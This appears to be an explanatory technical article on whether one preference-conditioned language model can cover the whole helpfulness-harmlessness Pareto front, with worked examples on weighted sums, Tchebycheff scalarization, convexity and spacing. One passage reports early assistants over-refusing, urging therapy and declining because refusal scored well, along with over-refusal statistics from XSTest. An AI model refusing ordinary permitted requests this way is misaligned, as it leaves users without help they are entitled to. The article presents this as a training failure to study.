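# Can a single preference-conditioned language model cover the whole helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off front?

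## What is the helpfulness-harmlessness front, and what would covering it mean?

A preference-conditioned language model generates text from a user's request and a statement of how much each of several goals should count in the answer. One common pair of goals is helpfulness, which means doing what the user wanted, and harmlessness, which means not assisting injury, crime or abuse. The two goals agree on many requests but conflict on others. For example, a full answer to a question about explosives may help the person asking but endanger someone else, while a refusal avoids the danger but doesn't help the person asking. Many compromises lie between those extremes. The Pareto front is the set of compromises where improving on one goal always means giving up some of the other. A model that covered the front could deliver any point on it on request, so its developer would not have to fix one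 balance for all users. It is not obvious that a single model can do this.

### How a response gets two scores

Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response y is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. The model is thus a distribution over responses, written π(y | x). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, call a rule for choosing actions a "policy", and they use the word for language models too.

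To shift these probabilities in training, developers need a score for how good a response is, which a reward model supplies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the human judgments that much later work on the two goals relies on. Their crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations the workers wanted help with a task and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

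A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. Only the differences between these numbers matter. Under the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so if A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%.

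Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Pushed far enough, this exploits errors in the reward model and stops improving the answers. Developers therefore often subtract a cost for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

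total reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the model closer. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, whereas *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) started from 0.2. The two values are not directly comparable because the reward scales differ, but the choice of β matters within any one experiment because a strong penalty prevents the model from learning some behaviours.

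Given one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, a policy has two expected scores. J_help is the average helpfulness reward over prompts and the policy's responses to them. J_harm is the same average for the harmlessness reward, with higher values meaning safer. The pair J = (J_help, J_harm) is the policy's position on a plane.

### Dominance, the front and the preference weight

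In this invented example, helpfulness and harmlessness are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A policy that complies with everything might score (0.9, 0.2), and one that refuses nearly everything might score (0.2, 0.9). A policy that answers carefully, with warnings and omissions where appropriate, might score (0.6, 0.6). A mixture is a policy that chooses at random between behaviours. If it chooses between the two extreme policies by coin toss before each request, its expected scores are their average, (0.55, 0.55).

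The careful policy beats the coin-tossing one on both scores. In general, one policy dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. None of the complying, refusing and careful policies dominates another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that nobody can name the best of such a set without knowing more about how to rank the objectives.

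A preference weight provides that information. It is a number w from 0 to 1 that gives helpfulness its share of importance and leaves 1 − w for harmlessness. The simplest way to use it is a weighted sum:

J_w = w · J_help + (1 − w) · J_harm

At w = 0.5, the careful policy scores highest, with 0.6 against 0.55 for each of the two extremes. At w = 0.9, the complying policy scores highest, with 0.83. Some fronts also contain points that do not score highest at any weight.

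A conditioned model takes w as an extra input, so that π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, w). Lee and colleagues supply w in words by putting a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. In an example they give, the user asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model lists game from ducks to moose and bear. At equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

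### How strongly the two goals conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness trade off only if their reward models rank some responses differently. If both models ranked the possible responses to every prompt in the same order, one response to each prompt would top both rankings, and the front would shrink to a single point.

Bai and colleagues first found the conflict in their reward models. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The conflict also appeared in the assistants they trained, many of which, at an early stage, urged users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. They suggest this happened because a flat "I can't answer that" already gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being helpful takes skill.

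They attributed part of the conflict to their own data. Because workers had picked the more harmful response, the models learned what to avoid but saw no examples of a skilled reply to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the person out of it. The conflict also eased as the reward models grew. When the team weighted the harmlessness comparisons ten times as heavily in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion.

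The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness persists in small reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 of them on the same kind of comparisons and tested them on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution. When a proper answer was the right response, models trained only on harmlessness scored it highest in 5.8% of cases, against 91.4% for models trained only on helpfulness. When refusal was right, the harmlessness models scored it highest in 98.7% of cases and the helpfulness models in 11.5%. Models trained on both goals scored the right response highest in 63.9% of the cases that called for an answer and 86.1% of those that called for refusal, below the specialist models in each case.

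Lee and colleagues directly measured the disagreement between the two scorers that they then used for training. They took responses from a model tuned for neither goal and counted how often both scorers put a pair of responses in the same order. The scorers agreed on 26.0% of pairs for prompts from HH-RLHF, the public version of the data that Bai and colleagues gathered, and on 26.1% for BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests, compared with 50% expected by chance. The Spearman rank correlations, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), were −0.652 and −0.657, respectively.

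A second task, summarizing Reddit posts, had no such conflict and hardly any trade-off. A scorer of summary quality and a scorer of faithfulness to the post agreed on 43.8% of pairs, not far from chance. A conditioned model trained with these two scorers gave nearly identical responses at every weight, and even models trained separately for each weight differed only slightly in their scores.

So there is a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness to cover. But the 26% does not show the shape of the front, because it describes ordinary responses and the front depends on the best ones. A rare response that is both very helpful and very harmless would barely change the average. The figure also depends on two particular scorers, which may misjudge what people would call helpful or harmless.

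### Why one model

The direct way to serve many preferences is to run RLHF once for each. Lee and colleagues did this for eleven evenly spaced weights, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 101.94 GPU-hours on A100s. Their single conditioned model took 8.95 GPU-hours, about as much as one of the eleven runs. Separate training also leaves eleven sets of parameters to store and serve, though this is less of a burden when training changes only a small add-on module, as it did here. A user who wants w = 0.25 also has to settle for the model trained at 0.2 or 0.3.

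One could also keep a small portfolio of models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes a way to pick a limited number of preference weights so that every possible preference is close to one of them. An illustration with three objectives uses 48. However, similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, and evenly spaced weights can produce nearly redundant models.

Another reason to want the whole range, besides cost, is that an engineer who fixes the weighting in advance is guessing both what users want and how the weighting will affect behaviour. Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such decisions. Preferences also change, and a conditioned model could adapt without a new training run.

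### What covering the front would require

In the classical definition, given by Hayes and colleagues, a coverage set contains at least one optimal policy for every utility function a user might have. The set can be smaller if every user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives than if it can be any increasing function of them. This definition describes a collection of policies, but here a single network has to produce them all on request. To cover the front, it must meet several requirements, and it can meet some and fail others.

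The points on a front have to be achievable, so a front is always defined for a particular class of policies, such as models of a certain size that may also be kept near a reference model by a KL penalty or limited to short answers. Lee and colleagues, for example, cut responses off at 128 tokens. It may also matter whether one network can represent all the policies. Eleven separate models might each reach a point that a shared model, using the same parameters for every preference weight, cannot reach.

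Training can miss an achievable point on the front if the objective never favours it. On some fronts, an objective built on weighted sums will miss some efficient balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, however long the model is trained.

The finished model must then produce the right point on the front when the user states a preference. Researchers call this steerability, meaning how far and how reliably the outputs change when the stated preference changes. Steerability fails when the model collapses, giving the same behaviour or only a few behaviours for different preferences. In the Reddit example, the outputs collapsed because the scorers left almost no trade-off, but a model can also collapse on a long front because training failed to teach it to use the preference weight. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports the extent of the front and compliance with the stated preference separately.

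Covering the front also depends on how the model's responses are spaced along it. A model that lists game animals at every weight above 0.5 and refuses at every weight below it reaches both ends of the front but offers nothing in between. A user who wants a cautious answer can't get one, however finely they adjust the weight.

Finally, the result has to hold for prompts the model did not see in training. J is an average over a set of prompts, so a front measured on BeaverTails, where refusal is mostly correct, may differ from one measured on everyday questions.

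### Three measures

Hypervolume is the usual summary of a whole front. With two objectives, it is the area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point to each score pair, counting overlaps once. The reference point must be worse than everything under comparison. The three policies above score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). With the reference at (0, 0), the covered area is 0.9 high up to a helpfulness of 0.2, 0.6 high from there to 0.6, and 0.2 high from there to 0.9, for a total of 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.48. Without the careful policy in the middle, the total falls to 0.32. Hypervolumes from different studies are rarely comparable because the result depends on the reference point.

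Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weight produced which point, but the inner product does. To calculate it, we multiply each of the model's scores at a given weight by the weight on that objective, add the results, and average over a grid of test weights. If the model complies at w = 1, answers carefully at w = 0.5 and refuses at w = 0, the three values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.8. A model that reversed the two extremes, refusing at w = 1 and complying at w = 0, would get 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a mean of 0.33, but its hypervolume would still be 0.48. However, the inner product changes little when the middle of the front is missing. If the first model also complied at w = 0.5, its mean would fall only from 0.8 to 0.78.

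Spacing needs its own measures. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses two, both based on the straight-line gaps between neighbouring points. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and it is 0 when all gaps are equal. The gap ratio is the largest gap divided by the smallest, and it is ideally 1. In the running example, both gaps are exactly 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0 and the gap ratio is 1. Moving the middle point to (0.8, 0.4) changes the gaps to 0.22 and 0.78, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.55 (using the population standard deviation) and a gap ratio of about 3.5.

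Evenly spaced points can still score poorly. On a simple treasure-hunting benchmark, Jiang and colleagues tested a method that merges separately trained models. Its gap ratio was nearly perfect, at 1.04, but its points lay below the front, and its hypervolume was about a fifth lower than the best method's.

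## When does a weighted sum of rewards miss part of the front?

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, each scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness). It can refuse, which scores (0, 1). It can comply in full, which scores (1, 0). Or it can give partial help, such as general information without the dangerous details, which scores (0.4, 0.4).

If the model must settle on one response, all three are on the Pareto front, because none of them dominates another. A user who dislikes both extremes may well want partial help. But at preference weight w, the weighted sums are:

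- refuse: w · 0 + (1 − w) · 1 = 1 − w
- comply: w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0 = w
- partial help: w · 0.4 + (1 − w) · 0.4 = 0.4

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so partial help loses at every weight, and trying more weights doesn't change that. Even at w = 0.5, where the two extremes tie, partial help scores 0.1 lower than they do.

Whether the partial answer ever wins depends on its scores. If it scored (0.7, 0.7), its weighted sum would be 0.7 at every weight, and it would win for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. The dividing line is (0.5, 0.5), where it would tie with both extremes at w = 0.5 and lose at all other weights.

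### Why no weight works

On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). A higher sum gives a parallel line further up and to the right, so the best response at a given weight is the last one the line touches as it moves in that direction. Changing w only changes the slope. Partial help lies below the segment that joins refusing and complying, so at every weight at least one of those two has a higher sum.

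The same holds for any point P that is worse on both scores than some average of two other points, A and B. The weighted sum for that average is the same average of A's and B's weighted sums, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. P's weighted sum is lower still, so either A or B beats P at every weight.

A weighted sum of rewards finds only points that are best at some weight. These are called supported points, because a line can rest against the achievable set there. Das and Dennis described this weakness for optimization problems in general in 1997, and Vamplew and colleagues warned of it in reinforcement learning in 2008, for fronts that sag inwards between their ends.

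*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a convex coverage set as one that contains at least one best policy for every weighting of the rewards, and only policies that are best for some weighting. In the example, refusing and complying make up the convex coverage set, while the Pareto front also contains partial help. A user whose preferences are a weighted sum loses nothing if partial help is left out. The survey gives the case of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. An owner who prefers the mixed site, perhaps to satisfy clients with different interests, may have a preference that no weighted sum can express.

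### Two methods that select partial help

Tchebycheff scalarization scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the ideal point z set to the best achievable score on each objective, the cost to minimize is:

T = max{ w · (z_help − J_help), (1 − w) · (z_harm − J_harm) }

Here z = (1, 1). At w = 0.5, refusing falls short by 1 on helpfulness, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. Complying has the same value because of its shortfall on harmlessness. Partial help falls short by 0.6 on each objective, which gives a value of only 0.3. It is the best choice for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

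Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that varying the weights in this formula, with all of them positive, recovers every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not policies may be random. Their version places the ideal point very slightly above the best scores. The method can also return a policy that ties with another on one objective and scores lower on the other, such as one scoring (0.8, 0.2) when another scores (0.8, 0.7). Roijers and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny multiple of the summed shortfalls.

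The constraint method sets a floor on one objective and maximizes the other:

maximize J_help subject to J_harm ≥ c

Any harmlessness floor above 0 and up to 0.4 rules out complying. Partial help is then the best option, with a helpfulness of 0.4 against 0 for refusing. A floor above 0.4 leaves only refusal. A floor expresses a different kind of preference from a weight, because any policy that misses the floor, however helpful, ranks below every policy that meets it.

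### What changes when the model can choose at random

If the model instead chooses between refusing and complying with equal probability, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5). This beats partial help on both objectives, so partial help is no longer on the front. By changing the probabilities, the model can reach every point on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is now the whole front. All of these points tie for the highest weighted sum at w = 0.5, so maximizing the sum doesn't determine which one the model reaches.

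The other two methods also stop selecting partial help. At w = 0.5, the coin toss has a Tchebycheff loss of 0.25, compared with 0.3 for partial help. With a harmlessness floor of 0.4, complying 60% of the time scores (0.6, 0.4), which is as harmless as partial help and more helpful.

An expected score is the sum of each response's probability times its score, so mixing two sets of probabilities in any proportion mixes their expected scores in the same proportion. Every point on the line between two achievable score pairs is therefore achievable too, which makes the set of achievable pairs convex. The front of a convex set never curves inward, so each point on it maximizes some weighted sum of the two scores.

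The convexity result is harder to prove for decisions made over many steps, because early choices affect which situations come later. Researchers usually model these decisions as a Markov decision process, in which a policy chooses an action in each state. The action yields rewards, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Researchers have proved versions of the convexity result for these processes under different conditions.

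Roijers and colleagues discuss mixture policies, which pick one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. In problems that never end, where a fixed discount factor makes later rewards count for less, mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set are enough to match or dominate every other policy. They conclude that the larger Pareto set is necessary only if several policies are wanted, users' preferences might not be weighted sums, and policies must be deterministic.

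Most learned policies instead sample a new action at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of scores such policies can achieve is convex if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded and later rewards are discounted. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregular. Convexity means that every Pareto optimal policy is best under some weighted sum, possibly one that gives an objective zero weight.

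Qiu and colleagues study episodes of a fixed length, again with finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed starting state. They show that the set of expected scores is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. When policies can choose actions at random, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. Weighted sums may miss some Pareto optimal policies if only deterministic policies are allowed.

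Two further results describe the corners:

- Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that deterministic policies achieve all of them. They assume a finite, discounted problem in which every state has some chance of being the first.
- Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a polytope for long-run average costs. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that any fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of states. The best policy under any strictly increasing scoring rule is then a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. With two objectives, two are enough.

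*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that, in any class of policies, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards with all weights positive is Pareto optimal within that class. It also shows that if the class's set of scores is convex, every Pareto optimal policy in it maximizes some weighted sum, though one or more weights may have to be zero. This second result applies to a language model only if the policies it can represent have a convex set of scores.

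### Does text generation meet the conditions?

A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action is the next token. The vocabulary is finite, and a limit on response length makes the number of states finite too. Appending a token changes the text in the same way regardless of which reward model later scores it. We can treat drawing a random prompt as the first step from a fixed starting state, and rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues' conditions then hold for a model that can freely set the probability of every token in every state.

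Keeping the model near a reference model preserves convexity. A mixture of two policies has a KL divergence from the reference no larger than the average of the two policies' divergences, so if both policies stay within a KL limit, the mixture does too. A KL penalty works like a third objective, closeness to the reference model, with a fixed weight.

A language model can also carry out a mixture on its own. Suppose refusals begin with "Sorry" and full answers begin with "Sure". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, sampling the first token randomly selects a refusal or a full answer, and the model then continues consistently with that token.

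If the two behaviours can begin alike, the model needs to track how likely each one is given the tokens so far. Grand-Clément's proof includes a method for this. Suppose the refusing policy starts with "I" 90% of the time and the complying policy 10% of the time. After an equal mixture of the two writes "I", refusal's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The mixture then draws the next token using 0.9 times the refusing policy's probabilities plus 0.1 times the complying policy's, and it updates the shares after each token. The finished responses have the same distribution as if the model had tossed a coin at the start to choose one policy.

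If a model is flexible enough and samples its responses, its expected scores have no non-convex region. This result may not apply, or may not matter to users, for several reasons.

### Limited model capacity

A real network cannot represent every possible policy, and some restrictions produce a front that lies below the straight line between its endpoints. For example, a very simple model might write responses in two parts, making each part helpful with probability p, independently of the other. A response scores 1 on helpfulness only if both parts are helpful, and 1 on harmlessness only if neither is. The expected helpfulness and harmlessness scores are therefore p² and (1 − p)².

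At p = 0.5 this gives (0.25, 0.25), well below the coin toss at (0.5, 0.5). Every value of p gives a point on this model's front, since raising p improves one score and lowers the other. But the weighted sum w · p² + (1 − w) · (1 − p)² is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so weighted-sum training would miss all the points in between.

The problem here is that the second part ignores the first. Current language models condition each token on the earlier ones, so they can keep the rest of a response consistent with its beginning. A small or lightly adapted model might still do this badly, particularly if it has to learn a different mixture for every preference weight.

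A non-linear mapping from a model's parameters to its scores does not imply a sagging front, because the front's shape depends only on which scores the model can reach. The mapping may be highly non-linear and non-convex because responses are sampled, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues. But the front can still be straight. For example, if a model with one parameter, θ, complies with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise refuses, the probability is a curved function of θ, yet the achievable scores all lie on the straight segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

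A weighted sum can find the whole front even when the set of scores is not convex. Grand-Clément gives an example with two objectives in which, unlike in text generation, an action's consequences differ between the objectives. Policies that don't depend on history then reach only the points on a curve, which is not a convex set. Because the curve bulges outwards, a weighted sum can still select every point on it.

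Developers can also supply the randomness themselves. Before each request, the software around a conditioned model could toss a coin and give the model either w = 0 or w = 1. The expected scores would be the average of the scores at those two settings, whatever the network can represent. Allowing such coin tosses gives a convex set of expected scores for any model, so limited capacity creates a real gap only if the developer rules them out.

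### Greedy decoding

Many systems reduce or remove randomness when they generate text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gets the same response. For a single prompt, partial help is then on the front again, but no weight selects it.

Greedy decoding can also undo a mixture the model learned in training. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.51 and "Sorry" has 0.49, the model complies every time. Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely tokens, but less strongly. With only those two tokens, a 60% chance of complying becomes 69% at a temperature of 0.5.

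When scores are averaged over two prompts like the one in the example, however, a deterministic model can comply with the first and refuse the second. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), again better than giving partial help on both. With 1,000 such prompts, it can move along the segment in steps of 0.001.

Real prompts also differ in how dangerous they are, so as w rises, the policy with the highest weighted sum switches from refusing to complying at different weights for different prompts. Its average scores can therefore pass through many intermediate balances and form a smooth front on a benchmark, even though each response is either a refusal or full compliance, never partial help.

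### Training that stops at a poor solution

The convexity theorems concern the best policy for each weight, but training may not find that policy. Consider a model that can refuse or comply, and complies once in a thousand attempts. At w = 0.9, complying earns a weighted reward of 0.9, against 0.1 for refusing. But the expected gradient, which determines how training changes the model, is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of complying. At p = 0.001 it is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5. Training might end before the model has changed much, and the model would still almost always refuse at a weight where complying earns more reward.

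*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports irregular results when weighted sums are used to explore trade-offs in a language-model alignment task. It attributes them to the highly non-convex problem of training a network with billions of parameters. These results look like a missing region of the front, but difficulty in finding good parameters could produce them even if the front never curved inward.

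Training cannot get stuck at a point that is only better than its neighbours if the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, because the gradient is then small only when the objective is close to its best value. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) analyses when weighted and other combined objectives for language models satisfy this condition. Convex scores don't guarantee easy training. In the refuse-or-comply example, the scores are convex, yet the gradient almost vanishes at a poor solution.

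Replacing the weighted sum with a non-linear objective doesn't necessarily help cover the regions it misses. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a smooth approximation to the maximum over objectives, which could in principle reach those regions. When the approximation was sharp, however, most of the gradient went to a single objective, and the resulting updates were far larger than the training algorithm's safeguard was meant to allow.

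### Users who judge single responses

The comparisons so far use expected scores. A person who asks one question gets one response, and may not care that the model's behaviour balances out over thousands of other requests.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a user's utility function u, which turns a pair of scores into one measure of satisfaction:

- utility of expected scores: u(E[r_help], E[r_harm])
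- expected utility: E[u(r_help, r_harm)]

We can apply the utility function u to the average scores over many responses, or apply it to each response's scores and then average the results. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the second method with medical treatment, since patients care about the outcome of their own treatment. The two methods give the same value if u is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies in opposite orders.

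If a user values a response only by its lower score, their utility is u = min(helpfulness, harmlessness). The coin toss has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), whose minimum is 0.5. But each response it produces is either a refusal or full compliance, with a minimum of 0, so its expected utility is 0. Partial help gets 0.4 whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging.

The Tchebycheff cost shows the same reversal. The table compares the criteria at w = 0.5.

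| Criterion | Refuse | Comply | Partial help | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of expected scores (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected minimum (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tchebycheff cost of expected scores (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Expected Tchebycheff cost (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

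Partial help beats the coin toss only when the criterion is non-linear and applied to each response. A non-linear objective computed from average scores would favour the coin toss. Developers who adopt Tchebycheff scalarization to get careful partial answers therefore need to apply it to each response's scores before averaging.

Random behaviour has other drawbacks. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément adds that practitioners may find random choices hard to explain. With a language model, people can also ask again. If the model complies with a dangerous request half the time, independently on each attempt, someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting a full answer, so an average harmlessness of 0.5 per response overstates the protection. By contrast, someone who repeats the request to a model that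 gives partial help gets only more partial help.

Training for expected utility can be simple when the reward models score complete responses. Developers can compute min(r_help, r_harm) for each response and use it as an ordinary reward. Non-linear utilities generally make reinforcement learning harder because the utility of the total reward differs from the sum of the utilities at each step. This problem doesn't arise when the only reward comes at the end of the response.

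Rescaling the rewards can also let a weighted sum select partial help. If we take the square root of each response's scores before weighting them, the extremes stay at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but partial help moves to about (0.63, 0.63). It then has the highest weighted sum for w between about 0.37 and 0.63, even when the coin toss is an option. This rescaling doesn't change the order of responses on either objective. So for single responses, whether partial help is in a non-convex region depends partly on how the reward models scale their scores.

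### Claims that weighted sums "provably" fail

Several papers on language models mention the limitation without these conditions. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), no weighted sum can reach optimal points in non-convex regions. *One Model for All* (2026) claims only that weighted sums often fail there, and cites a textbook on convex optimization. Both are right about fronts that have such regions, but they don't establish that a language model's front has one. If a flexible model samples its responses, its front of expected scores has no such region.

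Lu, Wang and colleagues write that fixed weights "provably" fail to cover non-convex regions when language models are trained with online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from responses it samples during training. They cite Roijers and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues, who support the claim for deterministic policies. But both also explain that when policies may be random, mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set are enough. A model that samples its responses is a random policy, so the proof doesn't carry over to online training without a further argument about capacity, decoding or the users' utility.

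Their experiments suggest a different explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In some settings, changing the reward weights during training produced fronts that dominated those from fixed weights. In one comparison, average accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805, clarity rose from 0.977 to 0.988, and average response length fell from 837 to 827 tokens.

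A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights cannot be dominated on the rewards it was trained for. If another policy of the same class dominates a policy trained this way, either training stopped before reaching the maximum or the test problems differ from the training problems. The gains may well be worth having, but they are evidence about training and generalization and don't show that the front curves inward.

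*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) applies the claim to a narrower class of models, in which a gating network blends several expert models. It states that training the gating network on a weighted sum can reach only the part of the front inside the front's own convex hull. This excludes nothing, because every set lies inside its convex hull. The claim should refer to the hull's outer boundary, and it could then be true if blending the experts cannot reproduce a random choice between them. In that case the gap would come from the blended model's limited capacity, and a coin toss between experts before each request would still fill it in expected scores.

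The case against weighted sums is much stronger when each response is judged on its own. Someone who asks about a hazardous chemical may want a cautious, incomplete answer every time, and would not accept a random choice between a refusal and full instructions. If the cautious answer scores (0.4, 0.4), no preference weight ranks it above both the refusal and the full instructions, however large or well trained the model is.

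## Why do evenly spaced weights give bunched results?

If a language model is flexible enough and samples its responses, its front of expected scores never curves inward, so every point on it is best at some preference weight. But eleven evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced points, because many weights can lead to the same point and a very narrow range of weights can cover a long stretch of the front.

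### Flat stretches return their corners

The model in the earlier example can refuse, scoring (0, 1), comply, scoring (1, 0), or choose between the two at random. Its front is a straight segment, and all points on it tie at w = 0.5. On a grid of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, the best policy always refuses at the five weights from 0 to 0.4 and always complies at the five from 0.6 to 1.

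Lu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in each. Its front has three corners, at (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The first corner has the highest weighted sum when the weight w is below 1/6, the second when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when w is above 1/2. The edge between the second and third corners makes up more than three-quarters of the front's length, but the points inside it are optimal only at w = 1/2.

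In practice, nobody knows these special weights in advance, and a tiny error in the weight moves the policy to a corner. Even with the exact weight, the algorithm can return any policy on the edge. Lu and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which in their example reach only the corners.

Different prompts switch from refusal to compliance at different weights, so averaging over many prompts adds corners to the front. However, the results are only as well spread as those switching weights. If 80% of the prompts switch between 0.45 and 0.55, most of the front still lies between the results for two or three neighbouring weights on a grid of eleven.

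### How a KL penalty removes the ties

Adding a KL penalty gives each weight a single best policy. For one prompt, write the weighted reward of a response y as r_w(y) = w · r_help(y) + (1 − w) · r_harm(y). Training maximizes the average of r_w minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the best policy is:

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y) / β) / Z_w

Here Z_w is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this formula into the training objective turns it into:

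β · log Z_w − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_w, so no other policy does as well. The optimum, π_w, is the reference model with probability shifted toward responses with higher weighted reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a weighted reward higher by β, it is about 2.7 times as likely as the other under π_w.

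The policy π_w changes smoothly with w, so it no longer jumps from corner to corner, but it can change much faster at some weights than at others.

### How fast the scores move

Jiang and colleagues derive the speed at which a policy's scores move along the front as w increases. They subtract the KL penalty from both scores, so the two coordinates are F_help = J_help − β · KL and F_harm = J_harm − β · KL. For a single prompt, the derivation takes four steps:

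1. Let d(y) = r_help(y) − r_harm(y). As w rises, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate (d(y) − the average of d) / β. Responses that favour helpfulness more than average become more likely.
2. The average of d therefore rises at the rate Var(d) / β. The penalty cancels in F_help − F_harm, so this difference equals the average of d and rises at the same rate.
3. Because π_w is already the best policy at w, a very small change in policy leaves w · F_help + (1 − w) · F_harm unchanged. The two rates of change must therefore satisfy w · F_help′ + (1 − w) · F_harm′ = 0.
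4. Solving these two equations gives F_help′ = (1 − w) · Var(d) / β and F_harm′ = −w · Var(d) / β.

The speed is the length of this pair of rates:

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r_help − r_harm)

The variance is over responses drawn from the current policy, π_w. The square root only ranges from 0.71 to 1, so the variance accounts for most of the unevenness. If the model almost always refuses, the variance is close to zero and changing the weight has almost no effect. The variance is large when the model splits its probability between responses that the two reward models rate very differently. For a set of prompts, the same formula holds with the average of the per-prompt variances.

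### A model that can comply or refuse

Suppose the reference model complies and refuses equally often. The tilted formula then gives:

P(comply) = σ((2w − 1) / β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The table shows the probability of complying at three penalty strengths.

| Preference weight w | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
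| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.982 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

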